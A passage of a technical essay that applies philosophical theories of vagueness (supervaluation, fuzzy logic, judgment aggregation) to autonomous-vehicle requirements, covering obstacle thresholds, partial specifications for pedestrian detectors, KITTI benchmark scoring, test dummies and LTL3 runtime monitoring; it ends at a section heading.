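Fine imagines a blob of colour on the border between pink and red, so that "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both unsettled. "The blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing is both. "The blob is pink and pink" is unsettled, because it means the same as "the blob is pink". Both sentences join two unsettled parts, so no rule that computes the value of an "and" sentence from the values of its parts can give both results.

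Adding more truth values does not help. Suppose the half-mounted cyclist wears a mid-grey jacket, and that she is dark-clothed to degree 0.4, a pedestrian to degree 0.4 and a cyclist to degree 0.6. "She is a pedestrian and a cyclist" should be false, but "She is dark-clothed and a cyclist" should be borderline, because nothing in the meaning of "cyclist" excludes dark clothes. If f is the function for "and", both sentences have the value f(0.4, 0.6), so no choice of f can make one false and the other borderline.

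| | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian and cyclist | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 | false |
| Dark-clothed and cyclist | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 | borderline |

Supervaluation distinguishes borderline predicates that are logically linked from those that are not. The half-mounted cyclist is person 600 in the row of 1,001, where persons 300 to 700 are borderline. A sharpening sets a number k from 300 to 701 and makes everyone below k a pedestrian and everyone from k upwards a cyclist. It also sets the shade at which dark clothing begins, which is independent of k because no logical link connects them.

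| k | Is her jacket dark? | Pedestrian and cyclist | Dark-clothed and cyclist | Pedestrian or cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | yes | false | true | true |
| 500 | no | false | false | true |
| 650 | yes | false | false | true |
| 650 | no | false | false | true |

"Pedestrian and cyclist" is superfalse, "dark-clothed and cyclist" has no truth value, and "pedestrian or cyclist" is supertrue. A car that does not brake therefore violates the braking requirement under every sharpening.

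The disjunction "pedestrian or cyclist" is supertrue only because we made "cyclist" begin exactly where "pedestrian" ends. Someone could accept Lord Justice Waller's remark that a person scooting along on one pedal is not a foot passenger, and also insist that a cyclist has both feet on the pedals. The person scooting would then be neither a pedestrian nor a cyclist. If this way of drawing the boundaries is admissible, the disjunction is no longer supertrue. A specification writer who wants to rule it out has to state the link explicitly, for example as "anybody moving with a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist".

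### The fuzzy logician's reply

Bradley put fifteen criticisms of fuzzy logic to people who work with it, including the criticism that it cannot model penumbral connections. Engineers replied that fuzzy logic was never meant to do so. Bradley also discusses a more constructive answer, choosing the connective to suit the predicates. Where two predicates exclude each other, only Łukasiewicz's connectives model them well. He compares this with probability, where nobody would multiply 0.5 by 0.5 to find the chance that one roll of a die is both odd and even.

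Using Łukasiewicz's "and" for "pedestrian and cyclist" and the minimum for "dark-clothed and cyclist" gives the correct values, 0 and 0.4. But the value of an "and" sentence then depends on how its predicates are related as well as on their degrees, as Fine claimed. The modeller has to supply that relation for each pair, and a specification with 40 vague predicates has 780 pairs. A supervaluationist also has to list the links, but can state each one as an ordinary sentence and keep a single definition of "and".

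Using Łukasiewicz's "and" everywhere is no way out, since it makes a borderline statement less true when somebody repeats it.

### Checking a family of crisp requirements

A vague requirement corresponds to a family of crisp ones, with one member for each admissible sharpening. A system makes the vague requirement supertrue if it satisfies the whole family. For example, let "obstacle" mean "object taller than h", where h may be anything from 5 to 15 cm. "Brake for obstacles" then stands for all the requirements of this form:

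B(h): for every object x in the car's path, if x is taller than h, the car brakes for x.

The checker only has to test B(5), even though h can take infinitely many values. Anything taller than 7 cm or 12 cm is also taller than 5 cm, so a car that satisfies B(5) satisfies every other B(h). Since B(5) is itself in the family, "Brake for obstacles" is supertrue exactly when B(5) is true. More generally, the car must brake for anything that is an obstacle under at least one admissible sharpening.

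Families with a movable threshold are simple enough for machine-checked proofs. *Fine (1975): Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, an online file for the proof assistant Lean, uses such families to apply Fine's framework to words such as "tall". It covers comparisons, the sorites and links between predicates.

Braking for everything is unsafe as well, so engineers may want to add "do not brake for anything else":

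N(h): for every object x in the car's path, if x is not taller than h, the car does not brake for x.

The strictest version is now N(15). To make both requirements supertrue, the car would have to brake for everything taller than 5 cm and not brake for anything 15 cm tall or less. It cannot do both if a piece of timber 10 cm high lies on the road.

| | B(h) and N(h) at h = 5 | B(h) and N(h) at h = 15 |
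|---|---|---|
| The car brakes for the timber | true | false |
| The car does not brake | false | true |

Each crisp version can be satisfied by braking for exactly those objects taller than h. But no single behavior of the car satisfies all the versions, so the specification is impossible to meet, even with better sensors or brakes.

A checker can still use the family to detect a badly designed car. Suppose a car brakes for an object of 8 cm and then drives over one of 12 cm. B(h) is true of this car only if h is at least 12, and N(h) only if h is below 8. No h meets both conditions, so the pair is superfalse and the car has failed whatever the threshold for obstacles is. A checker can test for this in any recorded drive, because the verdict changes only where h passes the height of some object. If there are n objects, it needs to try at most n + 1 cases.

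### The repair with "definitely"

An object is definitely an obstacle if it is taller than every admissible h, which means taller than 15 cm. It is definitely not an obstacle if it is no taller than 5 cm. The engineers can therefore write:

- Brake for anything that is definitely an obstacle.
- Do not brake for anything that is definitely not an obstacle.

These two requirements are crisp and a car can satisfy both. For the 10 cm timber, it may brake or not.

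The position of "definitely" changes when a car must brake. The car must brake for the timber to make "brake for obstacles" supertrue, that is, definitely true as a whole, but not to satisfy "brake for anything that is definitely an obstacle". An engineer who inserted the word there for emphasis would have raised the height at which the car must brake from 5 cm to 15 cm.

The operator also invalidates a familiar pattern of proof. If "this is an obstacle" is supertrue, so is "this is definitely an obstacle", so the inference from the first to the second is valid. In classical logic, a valid inference from φ to ψ always yields a true conditional, "if φ then ψ". But "if the timber is an obstacle, it is definitely an obstacle" is false at h = 5, where the timber is an obstacle but not definitely one. A proof tool that automatically turned valid inferences into conditionals would therefore produce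 errors.

Another drawback of the repair is that the car that braked at 8 cm and not at 12 cm now passes, because both objects lie in the permissive range. To catch it, the engineers can require that some single h between 5 and 15 cm makes B(h) and N(h) true of the whole drive. This requirement borrows from subvaluationism, the dual of supervaluationism, on which a sentence is true if it is true under at least one admissible sharpening. As a general account of truth, subvaluationism has the odd result that "she is a pedestrian" and "she is a cyclist" are both true of the half-mounted cyclist, while "she is a pedestrian and a cyclist" is false. It works better as a test for a whole drive, provided that the checker uses the same h for every object.

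### Why unanimity and not a majority

Demanding truth under every sharpening may seem too strict, since one could accept a sentence that most sharpenings make true. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, examine such rules with judgment aggregation, the theory of how courts and committees combine their members' verdicts on connected questions. Sharpenings take the place of the members. Three of them are enough to cause trouble. The following is their example, with "cyclist" and "dark-clothed" in place of their letters:

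| | Cyclist | Dark-clothed | Cyclist and dark-clothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening 1 | true | true | true |
| Sharpening 2 | true | false | false |
| Sharpening 3 | false | true | false |
| Majority | true | true | false |
| Supervaluation | neither | neither | neither |
| Subvaluation | both | both | both |

The majority accepts two sentences but rejects their conjunction. A checker using majority rule could report that someone is a cyclist, that she is dark-clothed, and that a requirement about dark-clothed cyclists does not apply to her.

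Their main theorem is that supervaluation is the only rule that meets five conditions:

1. The rule gives a result for every possible combination of classical verdicts.
2. It accepts whatever follows logically from the sentences it accepts.
3. If all the sharpenings agree about every sentence, it adopts their verdicts.
4. Its verdict on a sentence depends only on the sharpenings' verdicts on that same sentence.
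5. Every sharpening makes a difference to the result in at least one situation.

In the proof, a group of sharpenings is sufficient for a sentence if the rule accepts the sentence when it is true on exactly the sharpenings in that group. By conditions 2 and 4, a group that is sufficient for one sentence is sufficient for any other. Suppose that one group is sufficient for "cyclist" and another for "dark-clothed". The rule must then accept the conjunction, which is true on exactly the sharpenings in both groups, so their overlap is also sufficient. Taking overlaps repeatedly gives a smallest sufficient group. By condition 5, this group contains every sharpening, so the rule requires unanimity. The argument is subtler when there are infinitely many sharpenings, as when h can be any length from 5 to 15 cm, but the theorem still holds.

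Raising the quota above a simple majority can prevent contradictions, but only a quota of 100% guarantees condition 2. Suppose that 70 of 100 sharpenings make somebody a cyclist, 70 make her dark-clothed and 40 make her both. A rule that requires more than two thirds accepts both simple sentences but neither their conjunction nor its negation, which violates condition 2. List and colleagues show that such a quota never yields a contradiction for two sentences with their conjunction, disjunction and negations.

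Engineers usually want every sentence to be either true or false, but no rule can provide that and meet all five conditions. If one gives up only condition 5, a single sharpening determines the verdict on every sentence, at least when there are finitely many sharpenings. List and colleagues see this as the structure of epistemicism, in which one sharpening is correct but nobody can identify it. A fixed threshold has the same structure, except that the engineer knows which sharpening decides because she chose it.

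Majority voting is safe when the sharpenings differ only in the position of a single cut-off, because the majority then always agrees with the median sharpening. If the admissible values of h are spread evenly from 5 to 15 cm, a vote on what counts as an obstacle gives the same results as a fixed threshold of 10 cm. The vote therefore still produces a sharp boundary, and the boundary's position depends on how the values are spread. When a requirement contains several vague words, there is no reason to expect the sharpenings to differ only in a single cut-off.

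A critic is most likely to reject condition 4, because it allows "pedestrian or cyclist" to be true when neither part is. Philosophers including Michael Tye have objected to supervaluationism on that ground. Applying unanimity only to the simplest sentences, and working out compounds from the results with strong Kleene tables, breaks condition 4 and gives strong Kleene logic. The theorem therefore shows that the two sides disagree about whether to evaluate a compound sentence under each sharpening or build it from verdicts on its parts, but it does not refute Kleene's logic. The braking requirement favours evaluating the compound under each sharpening, because this gives the car a clear instruction for the half-mounted cyclist.

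### Vague events in video

In *Automated Reasoning on Vague Concepts Using Formal Ontologies*, D'Odorico and Bennett apply these ideas to perception, as part of a programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency, to detect 48 verbs of motion in video. They write sharpenings into the definitions as explicit thresholds. Under a given sharpening, one object is near another if the distance between them is below that sharpening's threshold for "near".

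One object counts as "approaching" another if the distance between them shrinks by more than a threshold over a short time window, and if the first object has moved closer to where the other was at the start of that window. The second condition excludes somebody who stands still while a car comes towards her. "Touch" also needs thresholds, because rectangles drawn around two touching objects may overlap slightly or leave a small gap.

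Defining a vague verb often involves other vague terms. A train's arrival at a station starts when it crosses the station's boundary, so defining "arrive" requires specifying where that boundary is and when the train has stopped. Sharpenings may also differ in the quantity they use. D'Odorico and Bennett note that "near" could depend on distance or on travel time. Similarly, "obstacle" might depend on weight or hardness instead of height, and a list of heights from 5 to 15 cm would omit those sharpenings.

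The researchers tested their program, ProVision, on "approach" and "hold" with 1,302 short videos in which people had drawn the rectangles by hand. They call the results encouraging, but the tests do not show how the definitions cope with an automatic detector's errors. They used supervaluation to write the definitions but ran them with fixed thresholds, set by hand to the values that gave the best detection. The program did not look for verdicts on which all sharpenings agree. Unlike an ordinary threshold, each of these is visible in the formula, so somebody else can change it and run the check again.

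### Objects with vague outlines

Sometimes an object clearly belongs to a certain kind and only its edge is vague. Bennett and Gomez Alvarez describe a house at the margin of a desert. There is definitely a desert, and the house is arguably but not definitely inside it. A logic whose objects are all exact areas of land cannot express this if "inside" has its exact geometrical meaning, because each area contains the house under every sharpening or under none.

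They solve this by treating the desert as a function that assigns an exact area to each sharpening. The desert is then a single object with many possible outlines, and the house lies inside some of them. The number of objects can vary too, since dry land crossed by a slightly moister valley is one desert under some sharpenings and two under others.

The same treatment suits a heap of gravel that has fallen from a lorry. Suppose that scattered stones begin 10 m ahead of a car, the dense part of the heap begins at 11 m, and the car must stop at least 2 m short of the heap. This requirement is supertrue only if the car stops within 8 m, because the strictest outline includes the scattered stones. The heap still counts as one object, not one for each outline. Bennett and Gomez Alvarez give a translation into a simpler logic that lengthens formulas only in proportion to their size, and they plan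 to try it on geographical databases.

### A supertrue cut-off

In the supervaluationist treatment of the sorites, each sharpening picks a value of k and makes person k − 1 the last pedestrian. "There is a last pedestrian in the row" is therefore supertrue, and the tolerance principle is superfalse. Many people find this conclusion incredible in epistemicism, and it may seem even stranger here because "person n is the last pedestrian" is not supertrue for any n.

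Supervaluationists can answer that "definitely, somebody is the last pedestrian" is true but "somebody is definitely the last pedestrian" is false. Perhaps people who reject the cut-off have the false sentence in mind. Fine also gives an example in which a quantified sentence seems to have a truth value that none of its instances has. Several people claim a throne, and each is a borderline case of "rightful monarch". "All the claimants are the rightful monarch" is false, since there can be only one, but it isn't false of any claimant that he is the monarch. It is then harder to insist that a "some" sentence can be true only if one of its instances is true.

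The consequence does little harm to a checker, because it works with crisp versions that each have a cut-off. It matters more when the checker has to report why a car failed. Suppose a car must give way to pedestrians and leave cyclists 1.5 m of room, and it does neither for the half-mounted cyclist. "The car broke one of these rules" is supertrue, but "the car broke this rule" is not supertrue for either rule. A developer can tell that the car is at fault without knowing which module to repair, and a court might not know which offence to name.

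Fine later moved to a different theory, proposing in *The possibility of vagueness* that vagueness concerns how a predicate relates to a range of cases, not to a single case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness, in 2020 he challenged the logical possibility of a borderline case. If he is right, it is a mistake to ask whether a single object is borderline, but one could still ask whether a car treated a series of objects consistently.

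### Who chooses the admissible sharpenings

Fine's theory leaves "admissible" undefined, so an engineer who follows it must decide for herself that h runs from 5 to 15 cm. Since "brake for obstacles" reduces to the case h = 5, the lower end works as a fixed threshold, and objects of 4.9 cm and 5.1 cm are treated differently. The requirement must also hold under every admissible sharpening, so a single one can prevent compliance. If a committee admits h = 3 because one member insists on it, every car must brake for objects of 4 cm. The same would happen if each annotator's standard counted as a sharpening and one annotator's standard was eccentric.

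The logic that Bennett and Gomez Alvarez use can at least record who made the choice. It attaches "definitely" to a named standpoint, which is a set of sharpenings that some party accepts. A specification could then distinguish what is definitely an obstacle for the regulator from what is definitely an obstacle for the manufacturer. This shows where they differ, but not which of them has drawn the range correctly.

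A range is easier to justify than a point inside it. Engineers could argue that a 3 cm ridge is clearly not an obstacle and a 20 cm block clearly is, without explaining why the line is at 10 cm rather than 9. They would still have to explain why the range ends at 15 cm rather than 16.

Some verdicts do not depend on the ends of the range. The half-mounted cyclist is a pedestrian or a cyclist whether k runs from 300 to 701 or from 100 to 900, and a car that brakes for an 8 cm object but not a 12 cm one fails for every h. These verdicts depend on the links between statements, so two assessors who accept the same links will agree on them even if they disagree about which sharpenings are admissible. However, whether a car must brake for a 4 cm object when nothing else is on the road depends entirely on where the range begins.

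## Specifications with separate necessary and sufficient conditions

An engineer who can't say which sharpenings of "pedestrian" are admissible can still describe some objects that are certainly pedestrians and others that certainly aren't. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) proposes writing requirements for learned components from such descriptions and calls the result a partial specification.

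Salay and Czarnecki start from ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles. The standard assumes that developers have a complete specification of each component and check every later stage against it. Nobody has one for recognising pedestrians, which is why developers train detectors on examples. Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the verification and testing methods the standard recommends, giving more weight to the highly recommended ones. They found that only about half remain usable without a specification, even if engineers can read the trained model's inner workings. A training set can't replace the specification, because it contains only finitely many of the infinitely many inputs a specification covers.

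### Two conditions and the gap between them

Let F be a classifier that answers yes or no to each input I. A sufficient condition S and a necessary condition N constrain it as follows:

if I satisfies S, then F(I) = yes

if F(I) = yes, then I satisfies N

Salay and Czarnecki's sufficient condition for "pedestrian" is that the object has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, and is in a standing posture. Their necessary condition is that it is less than 8 feet (2.44 m) tall. They claim only that both hold with high likelihood.

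| Object | Satisfies S? | Satisfies N? | Required answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person standing on the pavement | yes | yes | yes |
| Wheelchair user | no | yes | either |
| Litter bin | no | yes | either |
| Lamp post 5 m tall | no | no | no |

The result is a predicate with three regions. The outer two resemble "definitely a pedestrian" and "definitely not a pedestrian" in supervaluational semantics, but the middle one contains many clear cases as well as borderline ones. A wheelchair user is clearly a pedestrian and a litter bin clearly isn't, but the conditions leave both undecided, only because the writer had no rule for them. A detector that labels everything under 8 feet as a pedestrian satisfies both conditions, and so does one that labels only complete standing figures as pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki therefore ask for the strongest partial specification that anybody can write.

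The table has no row for an object that satisfies S and fails N, but such objects exist. A 3 m tall statue of a standing man has all the parts S requires but is taller than N allows, so the classifier would have to answer both yes and no. Salay and Czarnecki require a partial specification to allow at least one answer for every input, and their two example conditions break this rule. Adding "and is less than 8 feet tall" to the sufficient condition fixes the conflict. Shop mannequins of ordinary height would still count as pedestrians, so they suggest a constraint from context, such as that a pedestrian cannot be in a shop window.

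Both edges of the middle region are crisp if the words in the conditions are crisp. Height is measurable, but somebody has to choose the threshold. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) uses 9 feet in the same example. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, was 2.72 m tall, so he meets the 9-foot condition but fails the 8-foot one. The choice of threshold is still easy to defend, because hardly anybody is that tall.

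The boundary set by the sufficient condition is less secure. Salay and Czarnecki translate the condition into logic as "there are two different legs, two different arms, a torso and a head", with a clause connecting the limbs to the torso. To apply the formula to an image, a checker needs definitions of "leg" and "torso", which are as hard to specify as "pedestrian". They call this the grounding problem, and suggest describing bodies with a jointed wire frame that software can fit to an image, although developers would still have to train part of it on examples. Their formula also omits the English wording's requirement that the person be standing. The half-mounted cyclist, astride her bicycle with one foot on the ground, satisfies the formula, so a detector would have to label her a pedestrian. Under the English wording, whether it must do so depends on whether she is standing, which is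 no clearer than whether she is a pedestrian.

### What the conditions can test

Developers can use the sufficient condition to test for missed pedestrians by generating images of complete standing figures and checking that the detector finds every one. The necessary condition catches false alarms without human labels, since a car can measure an object's height with its lidar while driving and reject any "pedestrian" over 8 feet.

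Neither condition can reveal a mistake about an object in the middle region. Salay and Czarnecki add another kind of constraint, called an invariant, that can. If g is a change that should make no difference, such as adding snow to the picture, then F(g(I)) must equal F(I). The detector may classify the half-mounted cyclist as a pedestrian or not, but adding snow must not change the classification.

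### Objects that benchmarks do not score

Benchmarks for object detectors already use a middle region. KITTI's organisers mark parts of their images "DontCare", for instance where objects were too far from the laser scanner to label. Under the benchmark's rules, *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, a detection in such an area does not count as a false alarm. The main ranking also leaves out pedestrians who are mostly hidden, whose boxes are under 25 pixels high, or who are more than 30% cut off by the image's edge.

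These exclusions deal with poor evidence, but the way KITTI handles seated people is closer to a treatment of vagueness. Seated people have their own class, "Person_sitting", which *evaluate_object.cpp*, a copy of the scoring program, treats as a neighbouring class of "pedestrian". Labelling a seated person a pedestrian does not change a detector's score, and neither does ignoring her.

For example, suppose a detector draws a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high and labels it "pedestrian". The annotators drew a box of the same size 10 pixels to the left. The two share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so their overlap is 3,000 ÷ 5,000 = 0.6, which is above the required 0.5. For DontCare areas, the program divides the shared pixels by the area of the detector's box alone, which gives 3,000 ÷ 4,000 = 0.75, again above 0.5. Suppose also that the detector's other results are eight correct detections,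 two false alarms and two missed pedestrians, so that its precision and recall are both 80%. The effect of the new box depends on the annotators' label:

| Annotators' label | The detection counts as | Precision | Recall | If the detector had drawn no box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | correct | 82% | 82% | a missed pedestrian |
| Person_sitting | nothing | 80% | 80% | no effect |
| DontCare | nothing | 80% | 80% | no effect |
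| Cyclist | false | 73% | 80% | no effect |
| No label | false | 73% | 80% | no effect |

"Cyclist" is not a neighbour of "pedestrian" in the program. If the annotators labelled the half-mounted cyclist a cyclist, a detector that labels her a pedestrian is penalised twice, with a false alarm in the pedestrian score and a miss in the cyclist score. KITTI thus has an open region between pedestrians and seated people, but a sharp line between pedestrians and cyclists.

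Other datasets have similar regions. Annotators of the Caltech Pedestrian dataset could label figures "person?" if they found them ambiguous or easy to mistake for a pedestrian, and label groups "people" if they were too dense to separate. The scoring ignores both. The later EuroCity Persons dataset also has ignore regions for distant groups. "Person?" comes closest to a label for borderline cases, but it also covers blurred figures that would have been clear in a sharper photograph.

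### Standard test dummies

Regulators and consumer testers avoid the vague word by using a specimen. UN Regulation No. 152, on automatic emergency braking in cars and light vans, requires a test in which a soft pedestrian dummy, built to an international standard, crosses the car's path at 5 km/h. Euro NCAP, the European consumer testing programme, uses adult and child dummies with moving legs, and a dummy on a bicycle.

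Testing with standard dummies produces evidence that laboratories can agree on, since two of them can buy the same dummy and measure whether the car hits it. Logically, the method supplies a sufficient condition that only a handful of objects satisfy. A pass shows that the car reacts to those dummies in those manoeuvres, but not whether it would react to a wheelchair user or somebody bent over a pushchair. To test the half-mounted cyclist, a laboratory would have to build a dummy with one foot on the ground. Manufacturers also know in advance what the dummies look like, so they could tune a detector to them.

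### Human performance as the reference

Engineers can also set a requirement's limits by measuring what people can do. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, define an invariant with a measured range, under which an image change that does not affect people's decisions should not affect the machine's either.

Hu and colleagues altered images in eight ways, including frost, blur, noise and contrast. They measured the size of each change from 0 to 1, as one minus a standard score for how much visual information survives. Changes that people can't see, or that improve the image, count as 0. About 2,000 people, recruited online, saw images for 200 milliseconds each and chose "car" or "not car". For each type of alteration, five people judged every image in 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, which produced 80,000 judgements in total. No participant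 saw two versions of the same picture.

The permitted range ends where human performance drops by a statistically significant amount. With frost, people's accuracy held up to a change of 0.84, and their answers stayed consistent with those for the originals up to 0.91. With random changes of colour, both limits were 0.48. Within these ranges a classifier must meet two requirements:

1. Its accuracy on altered images is at least as high as on the originals.
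2. It keeps its original label at least as often as it does when the image has barely changed.

None of the 13 classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some fell far short, including one whose accuracy dropped from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast of small, low-resolution images changed. Others fell only slightly short, partly because of the test itself. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, went from 99.53% to 99.08% under added noise, and the standard deviation of that difference was 0.61 percentage points. To pass with that much uncertainty, it would have needed to score about one point higher on noisy images than on clean ones, which would put its accuracy above 100%.

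The limits do well on the reasons test, because people start to make more mistakes at those points. Their exact position is less well justified, because a larger experiment would make smaller drops in performance significant and so move the limits down. Each limit also holds only for one task and one kind of image. For example, the limit on accuracy under frost was 0.84 for ordinary photographs and 0.61 for low-resolution ones. The experiment was about cars, so a requirement on pedestrians would need new participants and new data.

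The second requirement is more useful for vague predicates because it needs no correct labels, so one can apply it to pictures of half-mounted cyclists without deciding what they are. But it limits how often labels change over many images, so a single changed label doesn't violate it.

### A web of related concepts

Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-level semantic web for hard-to-specify domain concept, Pedestrian*, tried to specify "pedestrian" through its associations with other words. They concluded that people differ on whether someone riding, carrying or standing on a bike is a pedestrian. They therefore collected words that occur near "pedestrian" in books or have related meanings, narrowed them down to 303, and searched more than 1.3 million tweets for sentences that connect them. This produced a network of 78 terms joined by 339 relations, such as "bus hit wheelchair".

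The network works better as a list of things that a dataset ought to contain than as a test of whether an object is a pedestrian. No checker could apply it as a test, and it leaves their question about bikes unanswered. Barzamini and colleagues noticed that "wheelchair" was prominent in the network but missing from their training images. They added 608 pictures of wheelchair users, retrained a detector and tested it on 106 new ones. Recall rose from 87.2% to 94.3%, and precision from 15.3% to 76.4%.

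The gain in recall matters most for safety, but it is smaller than the gain in precision. It may also be partly an artefact, because the correct boxes in this test surrounded the person and the wheelchair together, while the original detector had learned to draw boxes around people alone. A second version of the test used separate boxes. The published table shows almost no improvement on the 106 wheelchair pictures, but two pairs of its rows seem to be swapped. It gives the original detector a precision of 16.2% on a test set that combines those 106 pictures with some 7,000 others. The detector's precision on the 7,000 alone was 32.4%, and adding so few pictures could hardly have halved it. If the rows are swapped, precision on the wheelchair pictures rose from 16.2% to 48.5% and recall from 93.5% to 95.7%.

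### Does the open region excuse failures?

A car that hits a wheelchair user because its detector misclassified her as a litter bin violates neither of the example conditions. Critics could fairly call a specification that permits this worthless.

Part of the answer is to specify the car's behaviour while leaving the label open. Salay and Czarnecki compare "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" with "detect obstacles within 10 metres". They think engineers can specify the second completely and program it with lidar and radar. It is the stronger requirement, since every pedestrian is an obstacle. A car that avoids all obstacles will avoid the wheelchair user however its detector classifies her. "Obstacle" still needs a height threshold, as the piece of timber showed, but a seated adult is well above any plausible one. The substitution fails where the car has to treat people differently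 from things, for example when it can't avoid hitting one of two objects.

If "cyclist", like "pedestrian", has its own pair of conditions, a half-mounted cyclist may fall into the open region of both words. A detector could then label her neither a pedestrian nor a cyclist and still satisfy every condition, so the car would not have to brake. To prevent this, the specification needs a sufficient condition for the whole phrase "pedestrian or cyclist". *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) offers a simpler remedy. It finds the dictionary's "a person going on foot" inadequate and suggests writing "person" instead, so a car required to brake for any person within 20 m would have to brake for the half-mounted cyclist.

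Salay and Czarnecki also describe a fallback: when the detector reports a pedestrian with low confidence, a programmed rule treats any object under 8 feet as a pedestrian. A classifier that may abstain could trigger the same rule. But the fallback doesn't help if the detector classifies the wheelchair user as a bin with high confidence.

Such confident mistakes have to be addressed through the training and test data. In addition to the two conditions, Salay and Czarnecki require a second document that states what the data must cover, with more examples of the inputs where errors are most dangerous. A developer could then report the detector's recall on wheelchair users separately, so that the open region no longer hides failures on clear cases. The white paper also counts the dataset as part of the specification, so the required output for an object in the open region depends on how the annotators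 labelled similar objects.

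## Inconclusive verdicts in runtime monitoring

In runtime verification, a program called a monitor checks the events of a run against a formal requirement as they happen. The monitor returns a third value, an inconclusive verdict, when the events so far show neither that the requirement is satisfied nor that it is violated. This verdict may last only a few frames, whereas a partial specification leaves some objects undecided for as long as it is in force.

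Many monitors use Linear Temporal Logic (LTL), which resembles Signal Temporal Logic but measures time in discrete steps, such as video frames. Its atoms are either true or false at each step. "Always φ" and "eventually φ" have no time limit unless the writer adds one. "Next φ" holds in a frame when φ holds in the following frame. "φ until ψ" holds in a frame when ψ holds in that frame or a later one, and φ holds in every frame from the current one until then.

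### True, false and inconclusive

An LTL formula is true or false of a complete, infinite run, whereas a monitor has only a prefix, the frames recorded so far. The computer scientists Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart bridged this gap with a logic called LTL3. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, restate its definition. The verdict on a formula φ after a prefix u is

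- true if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ,
- false if every infinite continuation of u violates φ,
- inconclusive, written "?", otherwise.

For example, "the car eventually brakes" is inconclusive until the car brakes and true from then on. "The car never touches the kerb" is inconclusive until the car touches the kerb and false from then on. True and false verdicts are final, because every continuation of a longer prefix also continues the shorter one.

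*A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) describes how to build such a monitor from two finite-state machines. One tracks whether any continuation can still satisfy φ, and the other tracks whether any can still violate it. The monitor returns true once no continuation can violate φ, false once none can satisfy it, and "?" until then.

### Futures in place of sharpenings

LTL3 counts a formula as true if it is true in every possible future, just as supervaluationism counts a sentence as true if it is true on every admissible sharpening. Like supervaluationism, it is not truth-functional. Before the first frame, "the car brakes at some point" and "at some point the car is not braking" are both inconclusive, but their disjunction is already true because the car must be either braking or not braking in the first frame. "The car brakes at some point, or at some point its headlights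 are off" also has two inconclusive parts, but it is itself inconclusive, since the car might drive forever with its lights on and never brake. No truth table for "or" can give both results. Fine's argument about the blob between pink and red has the same structure.

Bauer and colleagues concluded that LTL3 could not be defined by building up from the parts of a formula. Amjad and colleagues show that this is true only of rules that combine verdicts. They instead assign each formula two sets, one of runs and prefixes that settle it as true and one of those that settle it as false, and combine these sets. The "true" set for a disjunction includes any prefix whose every continuation satisfies at least one part, even if the prefix settles neither part. They also regard "?" as the absence of a truth value, which is how supervaluationists describe a borderline statement.

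Engineers can use strong Kleene tables, as in *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018), if they accept a monitor that cannot detect tautologies and contradictions. Evaluating a prefix this way takes polynomial time, whereas computing an LTL3 verdict is PSPACE-complete, which means that nobody knows a polynomial-time method and most researchers doubt that one exists.

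The parallel with supervaluation is limited because one of the possible futures will happen, and later frames will show which. According to supervaluationists, no admissible sharpening is the correct one, so waiting for more frames would not identify it.

### Six frames of a drive

Suppose a monitor checks two requirements, with crisp atoms for "pedestrian ahead" and "the car brakes":

- Open-ended: always, if there is a pedestrian ahead, the car eventually brakes.
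- Deadline: always, if there is a pedestrian ahead, the car brakes in that frame or in one of the next three.

| Frame | Pedestrian ahead? | Car brakes? | Open-ended | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | ? | ? |
| 1 | yes | no | ? | ? |
| 2 | yes | no | ? | ? |
| 3 | yes | no | ? | ? |
| 4 | yes | no | ? | false |
| 5 | yes | yes | ? | false |

The open-ended requirement never gets a final verdict. After any prefix of the drive, it can still be satisfied, if the car brakes in every later frame, or violated, if there is a pedestrian in every later frame and the car never brakes again. Amjad and colleagues make this argument about the standard requirement that every request is eventually acknowledged.

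With the deadline, the car must brake by frame 4 for a pedestrian in frame 1. If it does not, no continuation can repair the violation, even if the car brakes in frame 5. The monitor can never return "true", because the car could always fail to brake in time for a later pedestrian. It therefore returns "?" forever for a car that always brakes in time.

### Requirements that no prefix settles

A prefix is good if all its continuations satisfy the requirement and bad if they all violate it. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart call a prefix ugly if no finite extension of it is good or bad, and they call a requirement monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. The deadline requirement is monitorable, since extending any prefix by four frames with a pedestrian and no braking produces a bad prefix. The open-ended requirement is not monitorable, because every prefix is ugly.

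Under a weaker definition, a requirement needs only one good or bad prefix. The requirement "b holds in the second frame, or a holds again and again for ever" meets this definition. If b holds in the second frame, the verdict is true at once. If not, every later prefix is ugly and further monitoring is useless. Requirements with no good or bad prefix are common. Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, cites a count by Bauer and his co-authors in which the monitor stays inconclusive for 43 of 97 formulas from a collection of common specification patterns.

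One remedy replaces "?" with a presumptive verdict, the verdict the requirement would get if the run stopped there. On the drive above, the open-ended requirement would be presumably false in frames 1 to 4 and presumably true in frame 5. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024), in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, argue that such verdicts can be arbitrary. Their example is a light that flashes on and off forever. The presumptive verdict on "the light is on infinitely often" depends only on the last frame, so it changes whenever the light turns on or off, even though the full run satisfies the requirement.

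### Fewer futures, or odds on them

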